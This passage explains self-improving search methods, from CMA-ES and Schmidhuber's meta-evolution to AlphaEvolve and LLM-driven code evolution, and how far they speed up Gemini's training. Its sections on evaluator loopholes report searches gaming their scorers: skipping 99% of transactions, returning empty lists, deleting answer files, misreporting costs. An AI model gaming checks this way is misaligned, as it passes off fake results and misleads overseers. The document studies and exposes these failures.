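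So once the step size fits, adaptation keeps the rate from falling and does not make it rise. This corresponds to the row of the earlier toy comparison in which the searcher improves exactly as fast as the task gets harder. Akimoto and colleagues prove it for the one-fifth rule. The expected number of evaluations to get from distance $R$ to distance ε grows in proportion to

$$n\,\log(R/\varepsilon)$$

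and they prove a lower bound of the same form. The lower bound comes from an idealized search that picks a random direction and then moves to the best point along that line, at no extra cost. With ten variables, even this search would only halve the distance about every 12 evaluations. Perfect control of the step size therefore can't produce acceleration on this problem. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) proves a steady rate for a wider class of functions, after a short period of adaptation.

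Progress does accelerate during that early period. If σ starts a million times too small, the percentage gain per evaluation is almost zero at first, grows rapidly for a few dozen trials, then levels off. Learning the covariance matrix takes longer. With Hansen's recommended settings, most of the old information in *C* is replaced after roughly 4*n*² evaluations, or about 400 for ten variables and 40,000 for a hundred. On a badly stretched problem, the search can end up orders of magnitude faster than with a round cloud. But it gets no faster than it would be on squared distance, because reshaping the cloud can at best make the problem equivalent to a round one.

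### Whether the improver has changed

In CMA-ES, the results of a run change the variation. The run updates the step size and the covariance matrix, which determine which candidates the program tries next. Resetting them to their initial values would slow the search. The five-step argument began with the claim that no result of a run can change the evaluator, the variation or the selection, and CMA-ES contradicts the part about variation.

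The swap test described earlier gives different results for the step size and the covariance matrix. Suppose a run on a stretched quadratic function has nearly finished, and the researcher restarts the search from its original starting point with the late settings. The late step size is far too small there, so by itself it makes the search worse than the initial step size would, until it grows back. The late covariance matrix improves the search from the start, because a quadratic function has the same shape everywhere. The run has therefore produced a better improver for that problem, though the same matrix could be worse than none on a problem stretched in a different direction.

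The opposite reading is that the improver is the whole procedure, including the equations that update σ and *C*. Those equations never change, and neither do the learning rates or the population size. With ten variables, the run can set 66 numbers (10 for the mean, 55 for the matrix and 1 for the step size), not counting its two running sums. Whatever their values, the program draws candidates from a single bell-shaped cloud. It cannot add crossover or split the cloud to explore two distant regions. The updates are a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense, and they do much of the optimizing.

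Both readings of the program are correct. The second is more relevant to recursive self-improvement, because a well-adapted CMA-ES is no better at adapting than a new one. If the problem changed shape halfway through, the program would adapt to the new shape using the same equations and learning rates.

Programmers can also make some of the remaining constants adjustable. Beyer and Schwefel describe nested strategies, in which an outer evolution strategy runs several inner ones for a while, keeps the most successful, and varies their settings. But the outer strategy's own settings stay fixed unless someone adds another level.

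### Schmidhuber's meta-evolution

In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student at the Technical University of Munich, proposed adding levels without limit. His diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, treats every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. One proposal, which he called meta-evolution, was to apply genetic programming to itself. If mutation and crossover are programs, they can evolve too, and further levels can evolve the programs that modify them.

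Evolving an operator goes well beyond tuning a step size, because the operator could be any procedure the programming language can express. But judging operators can take a lot of computation. If scoring one operator takes a run of 1,000 programs, trying 5,000 operators means scoring 5 million programs. If judging each operator one level higher, which modifies other operators, takes a search of that size, trying 5,000 of them means scoring 25 billion programs.

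Schmidhuber built much less than this. The thesis's abstract describes a simple language that could refer to and extend itself. He created it to illustrate the thesis's separate proposal for self-referential learning mechanisms. He put pressure on the language to organize itself and got a few results, but they showed no concrete cases of self-reference. He wrote that the available computers were clearly too weak to make such cases likely, and that he meant the thesis more to inspire than to give practical guidance.

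In slides for a later talk, Schmidhuber (2017) called the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". The thesis proposed a design but did not demonstrate a system that got better at improving itself. *Meta-Genetic Programming*, a later paper, let genetic operators evolve alongside the programs they varied and tested the idea on the parity problem, deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. Schmidhuber moved on to other designs, including a 1994 system whose learning algorithm was part of the code it could modify, and later the Gödel machine.

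Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn*, says that true metalearning is much more than adjusting "hyper-parameters such as mutation rates in evolution strategies". He requires the initial learning algorithm to be written in a language that lets it modify its own code in any computable way, within a framework that keeps only useful changes. CMA-ES does not meet this requirement, but it works reliably on ordinary problems, partly because a short run can learn its few adjustable settings.

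### Evolution strategies for language models

Researchers have recently used evolution strategies to tune large language models. The usual method for this is reinforcement learning, which uses gradients to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, instead changed all of a model's parameters at random, up to 8 billion of them. In each round they made 30 altered copies of the model, scored the copies' answers, and updated the parameters θ:

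$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{30}\sum_{k=1}^{30} Z_k\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the random noise that, multiplied by σ, produced copy *k*. $Z_k$ is the copy's reward, rescaled so that the average is zero, and α is a learning rate. The model moves towards copies that did better than average and away from the rest.

This version does not adjust its mutations. The noise keeps the same size in every direction throughout the run. A full covariance matrix for a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ distinct entries, so standard CMA-ES is infeasible.

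The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Qiu and colleagues compared their evolution strategy with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on seven models, giving each method the same number of evaluations. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with the evolution strategy, 17.9 with PPO and about 21 with GRPO. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same evolution settings throughout.

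Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless training included a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not, even without a penalty. The researchers suggest that a trick that works only for one exact set of parameters earns little reward when the method scores many nearby sets, but they had not tested that explanation directly.

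Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Both groups tested the same two models on Countdown:

| Model | Source | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
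|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The GRPO results differ much more between the groups than the evolution results do, so a weak GRPO baseline may partly explain the large advantage in the first paper. Differences in how the groups measured accuracy could also contribute.

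Abdi and colleagues found that as the evolution strategy trained a Qwen model on Countdown, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell about 10% from its best level. It kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The evolution strategy also moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO did. Each of its updates is a sum of random changes to every parameter, so it also alters parameters that have nothing to do with the puzzle. GRPO left about 95% of the parameters almost unchanged. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also reports that the two methods reach similar accuracy but change the model in different ways.

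Evolution strategies may be most useful where gradient-based training suits the task poorly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses one to train models to judge their own knowledge. The reward depends on how a model's answer to a question compares with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer, so it is awkward to use in training that handles one example at a time.

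Other researchers have reduced the computing resources the method needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each matrix of parameters from two much smaller matrices. In the simplest case, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this width the approximation adds about 0.1% to the sampling variance, under a simplified model of the reward. They also halved the number of evaluations needed for each random direction. In 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, their version did better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none when both ran for the same amount of time.

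## AlphaEvolve, a search in which a language model writes the variations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. Versions of Gemini, Google's family of language models, write the variations, whereas evolution strategies make them with random noise. One of the resulting programs sped up the training of Gemini itself, so AlphaEvolve can more reasonably be called self-improving than a search for antenna designs can.

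### The loop

Before a run, the user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program has to work, as Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, explain, but it need not work well. The system then repeats these steps:

```
D ← the starting program, with its score
repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick some programs from D, mostly good ones
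    build a prompt from the task, those programs and their scores
    Gemini reads the prompt and proposes an edited program
    the evaluator runs the new program and scores it
    add it to D if it is good enough
```

The database *D* is the population. According to Google DeepMind's announcement post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system uses two models. Gemini Flash, which is fast and cheap to run, generates many ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro generates fewer but better ones. The selection rules are meant to preserve variety as well as high scores. For example, the database may hold several populations that mostly evolve separately, or keep the best program of each length.

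AlphaEvolve uses the standard evolutionary loop, except that Gemini takes the existing program as input and can make a specific change, such as replacing a slow step. Each proposal takes far more computation than flipping a bit, so the method is worthwhile only if better proposals save many evaluations.

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why it helps to evolve programs. Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, without any triangles or loops of four links. A hill climber could add and remove single links, but the 1,225 possible links give 2¹²²⁵ networks, and the climber may well get stuck. The best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 links in a very regular pattern, so a short program can generate it. A search through short programs tends to try regular networks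 and avoid the many irregular ones where a hill climber gets stuck.

During a run, the programs in the database and the prompts built from them change. Gemini's parameters, the evaluator and the rules for picking programs stay the same. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a partial exception in their white paper, an option in which the model also writes instructions for its own prompts. These instructions evolve in a second database, so the run can change part of how it makes variations. In other respects AlphaEvolve adapts less than CMA-ES, which continually adjusts its own step size. Georgiev and colleagues say that letting the system choose its own settings and adapt its search strategy during a run would be a significant step.

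### What changed after FunSearch

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023. FunSearch also combined a language model with an evaluator and a population of programs. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. It also found better rules for packing items into bins. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison of the two systems from the white paper, and these are its main points:

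| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines of Python | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Proposals from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, further context and feedback |
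| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |
| Benefit from a larger model | None | Better results |

The last row matters most for self-improvement. A better language model makes AlphaEvolve a better search, so improvements to Gemini can feed back into it. Even a large improvement to Gemini would not have made FunSearch a better search.

Georgiev and colleagues measured this benefit on an autocorrelation inequality, a problem about mathematical functions. They ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with a model that cost about 15 times as much for input text and 30 times as much for output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it could not find the most elaborate solutions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones,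 perhaps because the weaker models' ideas added variety.

So a better model can improve AlphaEvolve's search, though how much depends on the problem. A separate question is how much the evolutionary part adds compared with just asking the model many times.

### Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products.

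In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 by 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight. The trick is to multiply sums of entries and reuse the results. For instance, the top right entry of the answer is normally $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. Strassen's method gets it from two of its seven products:

$$a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) + (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}$$

The two $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel, which leaves the right answer. This entry still takes two multiplications, but both products are also used in other entries. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 matrices, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

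Any method of this kind is a list of numbers. For each multiplication, 16 numbers specify how to combine the entries of the first matrix, 16 do the same for the second, and 16 specify where the product goes in the answer. If $u_r$, $v_r$ and $w_r$ are these three lists for multiplication *r*, a method with *R* multiplications is correct when

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

Here *T* is a fixed three-dimensional table with 4,096 entries, of which 64 are 1 and the rest are 0. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the others. With *R* = 48, there are 2,304 numbers to choose. They are hard to find, but a computer can check them almost instantly.

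AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for the 2,304 numbers by following gradients, rather than evolving the numbers directly. DeepMind provided a minimal skeleton, and over 15 mutations the run filled in and rewrote many of its parts, including the starting values, the measure of error and the rule for taking steps. According to the white paper, a program's main score was the smallest number of multiplications needed by any method it found. The evaluator rounded the numbers to the nearest whole or half before checking them, so a program could not succeed with a method that was only nearly correct.

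The reduction from 49 to 48 is only 2%, but it compounds on large matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be subdivided six times, so the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. This comparison ignores additions and the extra work of complex arithmetic, which the new method requires.

DeepMind's claim to have beaten a 1969 record also needs some qualification. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method uses 46, but it relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*, which doesn't hold when *a* and *b* are matrices. The method therefore can't be applied to blocks of a larger matrix, and AlphaEvolve's record covers only methods that can.

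In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one that doesn't need complex numbers. It still takes 48 multiplications but uses only fractions and whole numbers, so it also works for ordinary real matrices.

### The study of 67 problems

The announcement also reported tests on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

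In November 2025 Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, published results for 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on it for several. The team also reported failures and included problems they had tried only briefly.

Most of the problems used search mode, in which each candidate is itself a search program. The program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far, and its score is the quality of the best solution it reaches. One call to Gemini can therefore lead to a fast search through millions of possibilities. Broad searches tend to score best early in a run, while later the best programs make small refinements to an already good solution.

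Georgiev and colleagues call this "a new form of recursion" because the run optimizes a process of optimization. The recursion is limited, because the evolved programs search for mathematical objects and help Gemini write new programs only as examples in a prompt. A late program may also search poorly from a random start, as the late step size in CMA-ES did, because the run selected it for polishing a nearly finished solution.

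Several of the results depended heavily on people. One problem was to find small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of *q*² points. A set is Nikodym if every point in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. When *q* is a square number, mathematicians knew how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about $q \log q$, which is far fewer when *q* is large. The researchers then added to the prompt that the better size was possible, but not how to achieve it. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known result.

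AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and obtained a better construction, which improved on the best known result. On the related Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve found a construction, another Google system, Deep Think, proved that it worked, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

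AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements raised the score, and sometimes struggled when they didn't. On a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious score, the number of touching pairs, because it gave credit for getting close. The researchers concluded that the system was good at finding results that needed only the right combination of standard ideas, which nobody had taken the time to look for, and probably unsuitable where progress needed a deep new insight. They also thought that human experts could have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods, but AlphaEvolve let a few people attempt dozens of problems, typically with at most a few hours of preparation for each.

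Preparation can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. Preparation was easier for Georgiev and colleagues because most of their problems already came with a number to make larger or smaller.

They also noticed that they got better at writing prompts the more they used the system, and that specialists in a problem always got much better results than other users. Much of the improvement from one run to the next therefore came from people becoming more skilled at using the system.

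### Evaluators with loopholes

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One kind of flaw is checking a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000π*x*) equals 1 at each of these points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes the check even though it is negative over half of each interval.

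Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models, which were sometimes wrong. On some problems, the search also drifted towards trivial solutions that the evaluator had not ruled out. The researchers say designing an evaluator to avoid this is essential for finding anything new.

The typing error in the van's table of driving times was the same sort of loophole. A language model may make the problem worse, because it can read the task description and propose a deliberate shortcut that random mutation would rarely find, and the evaluator is no more likely to detect it.

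### How AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training

The best argument for calling AlphaEvolve self-improving is that it improved a *kernel* used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on a chip. This one multiplies enormous matrices, which it has to divide into pieces that fit the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them, which Google DeepMind reports made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

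The two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. If *p* is that share and 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, then

$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01, \qquad p\approx 0.053$$

Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%. The saving is still worth having because training a large model uses a great deal of computation.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google project that used AlphaEvolve to speed up a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The researchers started from code that experts had already optimized, and their evaluator ran each new version on a real TPU, Google's own AI chip. For the main kernel, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code on them, decrypted the results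 and rejected any version that gave wrong answers. Faster versions scored higher. The evaluator also sent Gemini detailed timings that showed where the code was slow.

The search used 100 chips and took less than 24 hours. Three changes made most of the difference to the main kernel:

- Handling eight steps of a loop together, so that the chip could reuse data it had already loaded, cut the time from 10 milliseconds to 7.8.
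- Splitting a large table in two, so that the chip could load one part while working on another, cut it to 6.3.
- Removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats nearly halved what was left.

The full operation became 2.5 times as fast, and two operations in another encryption scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. A programmer then reviewed the best program and merged it into the library. Gorantala and colleagues say that software could in principle check whether the new code is equivalent to the old, but that this is an unsolved research problem.

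The loop through Gemini works in a similar way but takes much longer. People choose a kernel and write an evaluator, and AlphaEvolve searches for a faster version of the kernel. Google puts the result into its training software, uses it to train a new Gemini, and at some point gives the new model to AlphaEvolve. The search takes days, while experts used to need weeks. The whole cycle takes months, according to the white paper, which describes the gains so far as moderate.

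At 1% per cycle, halving the training time would take 69 cycles, or about 35 years at two cycles a year, even if AlphaEvolve kept finding equally large savings in code it had already optimized. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, another important kernel, up to 32.5% faster. And it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

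A larger objection is that a faster kernel does not make Gemini better at proposing edits. The new kernel does the same calculation as the old one in less time, so apart from small rounding differences, training Gemini on the same data with either kernel would give it the same abilities, and AlphaEvolve would work equally well. Google could use the time saved for 1% more training, but that would make very little difference to the model.

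New versions of Gemini have nevertheless been much better than old ones, and the experiments with cheap and expensive models suggest that AlphaEvolve benefits from better models. A late Gemini would probably do better than an early one in a swap test. But most of that improvement could have come from Google's researchers. To measure AlphaEvolve's own contribution, Google would have to train two new models with equal resources, one with AlphaEvolve's discoveries and one without, and compare how well each proposed edits.

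AlphaEvolve could also improve Gemini by saving engineers time. If they spend days instead of weeks on a kernel, they can use the extra time to try new ideas, some of which may make the next model more capable. This effect could easily be larger than the 1%, but it is harder to measure and depends on what the engineers do with the time.

Google's operation as a whole improves itself in the weak sense, because it uses Gemini to speed up Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve alone does not, since no run can install its own results or retrain its own model. Google's loop is hardly recursive, because a 1% saving in training time does little to help anyone find the next improvement.

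### Google's claims in 2026

Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a product, which it previewed privately to cloud customers in December 2025 and made generally available in July 2026. Google DeepMind's May post, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists some early users. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic applied the system to the van's problem of finding short delivery routes and improved on its already optimized routes by 10.4%, which saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year.

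Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. This suggests that AlphaEvolve's performance on such problems does not depend on anything unique to Google.

Google DeepMind says in the May post that AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It proposed an efficient but counterintuitive circuit that Google built into those chips, which Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist for AI, described as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In another project, it took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast temporary memory, a task that had previously taken people months. In each of the post's examples, AlphaEvolve optimized another algorithm or a piece of hardware rather than its own search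 procedure, although Google DeepMind predicts that the next breakthroughs will come from algorithms that can "learn, evolve and optimize themselves".

Google's assessment in October 2026 was more cautious. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* has a section on the risk that AI will speed up AI research, which finds that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

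The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, sounded more confident. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since October, and in an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November, he attributed Gemini's recent gains and faster releases to advances in recursive self-improvement. Ten days earlier, on DeepMind's podcast, he had said that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini and used it to run experiments. He also said that the lab was still far from a complete loop, in which a system could develop successive generations of models without people. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, which reports both interviews, adds that Google did not disclose how much computing power the agents control or how much of Gemini's progress came from automated research.

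"Recursive self-improvement" probably doesn't mean the same as "end-to-end acceleration", so the October report and the November interview may be compatible. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. AI could help in these ways throughout the lab without making research much faster overall. If agents did a fifth of the work ten times as fast and people did the rest at the old speed, research would go only about 22% faster. The October report also covered only Argon, the first of the four models, so the pace may have changed afterwards.

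Kavukcuoglu was talking about Google's research as a whole, of which AlphaEvolve is only one part. Agents that choose and run experiments can affect what a model can do, while a faster kernel mainly affects how much the model costs to train. His claim therefore describes a more plausible route to recursive self-improvement than the 1% saving, but only the saving has a published figure.

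## A scheduling search that exploited its evaluator, and comparisons with plain sampling

Another search besides AlphaEvolve has exploited a flaw in its evaluator. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) describe a search for better database schedules. One program scored 21,277, more than four times the best earlier result, by leaving out 99% of the work. They found this program while comparing evolutionary searches that use language models. Their comparison and several others from 2026 also help show how much evolution adds to simply asking a model many times.

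### A schedule with one transaction

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes, such as a transfer between two bank accounts. Transactions that use the same data can hold each other up, and running them in a good order reduces the waiting. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, had already applied evolutionary search to this problem, with a simulator in which each read or write takes one unit of time. The candidates are programs that choose the order. A program's score depends on its *makespan*, the total time its schedules take:

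$$\text{score} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1+\text{makespan}}$$

Oved and colleagues gave each program three workloads of 100 transactions. They ran three searches forty times each, all with the language model GPT-5 mini. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, while EvoX and AdaEvolve adjust parts of their search method as they run. These were the best programs:

| Search | Score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
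|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99. The evaluator accepted this because its validity check tested only that no transaction appeared twice. For a workload of transactions 1, 2 and 3, it would reject the list "2, 2, 1" but accept "2". Cheng and colleagues had argued that computer systems suit automated search partly because it is easy to verify that, for example, a load balancer "schedules all assigned tasks". This evaluator lacked the equivalent check for transactions, which would also have been easy.

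Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs used this exploit, but they raised its average score to 4,766, the highest of the three searches. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which is lower than either of the other searches' averages.

OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same flaw less visibly. It completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third. Its score was only 13% higher than EvoX's, which could easily pass for ordinary progress, whereas a score four times higher than any before it would invite suspicion. The program saved 12% of the time by skipping 15% of the transactions, so it was probably no better at scheduling.

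Nothing in the loop could have corrected the mistake, because the evaluator gave its best score to a schedule with one transaction. An error in a fixed evaluator persists until a person notices it, and selection spreads the programs that exploit it. A follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), reports that in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit.

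More search is also more likely to find a loophole. If one run in 20 finds it, the chance of seeing it is 5% with a single run, 14% with three and 87% with forty. Oved and colleagues consider this a reason to do many runs, since the runs expose flaws in a benchmark, but that only helps if someone then inspects the winning program.

Evolutionary search found such loopholes long before language models wrote the variations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of anecdotes from researchers, including two about GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one test GenProg had to fix a sorting program, and the evaluator checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no elements out of order.

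In the other experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every candidate a perfect score. So the evaluator was not entirely part of the fixed core, because a candidate could alter the files it relied on. Deleting them improved neither the programs nor the search.

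Lehman and colleagues point out that a loophole is often easier to reach than a real solution. A program that returns one transaction is easier to write than one that puts a hundred in a good order.

### One run or forty

The scheduling task was one of five in the experiment by Oved and colleagues. PRISM is about allocating work to servers that run language models, and Cloudcast is about sending data to many places cheaply. The other two are geometry problems. In circle packing, the goal is to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In the Heilbronn problem, the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

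Each of the forty runs lasted 200 steps and produced one new program per step, so each search proposed 8,000 programs per task. The researchers used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any number of runs of any length. The table gives the expected score for one full run and for the best of forty. Higher scores are always better.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
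| PRISM | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 | 4,766 → 21,277 |
| Circle packing | 2.6141 → 2.6360 | 2.5472 → 2.6234 | 2.6137 → 2.6358 |
| Heilbronn (hundredths) | 2.955 → 3.523 | 2.931 → 3.388 | 3.039 → 3.498 |

EvoX ranks last on Cloudcast with one run and first with forty. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs, so the wrong method could easily come first.

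However, the Cloudcast reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. In the follow-up, the researchers found that EvoX's top program on Cloudcast had misreported its own transfer costs, and once they corrected for this, EvoX and AdaEvolve were about level. On Heilbronn, where the evaluator does check results properly, AdaEvolve leads with one run and EvoX leads with forty, but by less than 1%.

The best way to divide a budget into runs also varies. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX does best with four runs of 196 steps, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. AdaEvolve gained nothing on transaction scheduling after step 40, probably because the two runs that exploited the loophole had found it by then.

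### Two simple baselines

All three of these searches are evolutionary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. *Independent sampling* gives a language model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. *Sequential sampling* generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a few of them when asking for the next batch. It picks these at random from the programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, so it has almost no selection in the usual sense.

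The last two columns show on how many problems each baseline matched or beat the evolutionary system.

| Problems | Budget for each problem | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine-learning contests | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 | 6 |
| 10 optimization contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |

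In a fourth domain, the methods had to design *scaffolds*, programs that decide how to call a language model to answer a question, in this case from a mathematics competition. Each search tested 50 or more scaffolds and picked the one with the best score. Each score came from only 90 answers, so the searches mostly picked scaffolds that had been lucky. On new questions, all the winners did worse than a hand-written scaffold that asked the model several times and took the most common answer. When the researchers tested the winners more thoroughly, they found no clear difference between those from ShinkaEvolve and those from independent sampling.

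Gideoni and colleagues conclude that gains often credited to the search method come from other parts of the set-up, such as the search space. On a problem called the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the study also reached 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that a solution could combine eight terms instead of four, all three methods reached 0.3482. This human-designed formulation lowered the bound by roughly twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

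Another source is advice in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with the hints, and in one of three without them. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because the hints were written to prevent mistakes specific to ShinkaEvolve. So when each system uses its own prompt, the comparison partly measures the prompts.

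On the 11-dimensional sphere problem, both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593, so the study doesn't show that sampling could replace AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem because the experiments were expensive.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Researchers often compare evolution with independent sampling by letting both propose the same number of programs. This favours evolution, which uses more computation per proposal because its prompts include earlier programs. In the follow-up by Oved and colleagues, each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. The researchers repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens, which gave sampling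 about six times as many attempts. They also re-ran leading programs and removed those that exploited the evaluator.

On transaction scheduling, the ratio of AdaEvolve's best score to that of sampling fell from 5.06 to 1.02. Across three searches and five tasks, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was ahead by 23% to 28%.

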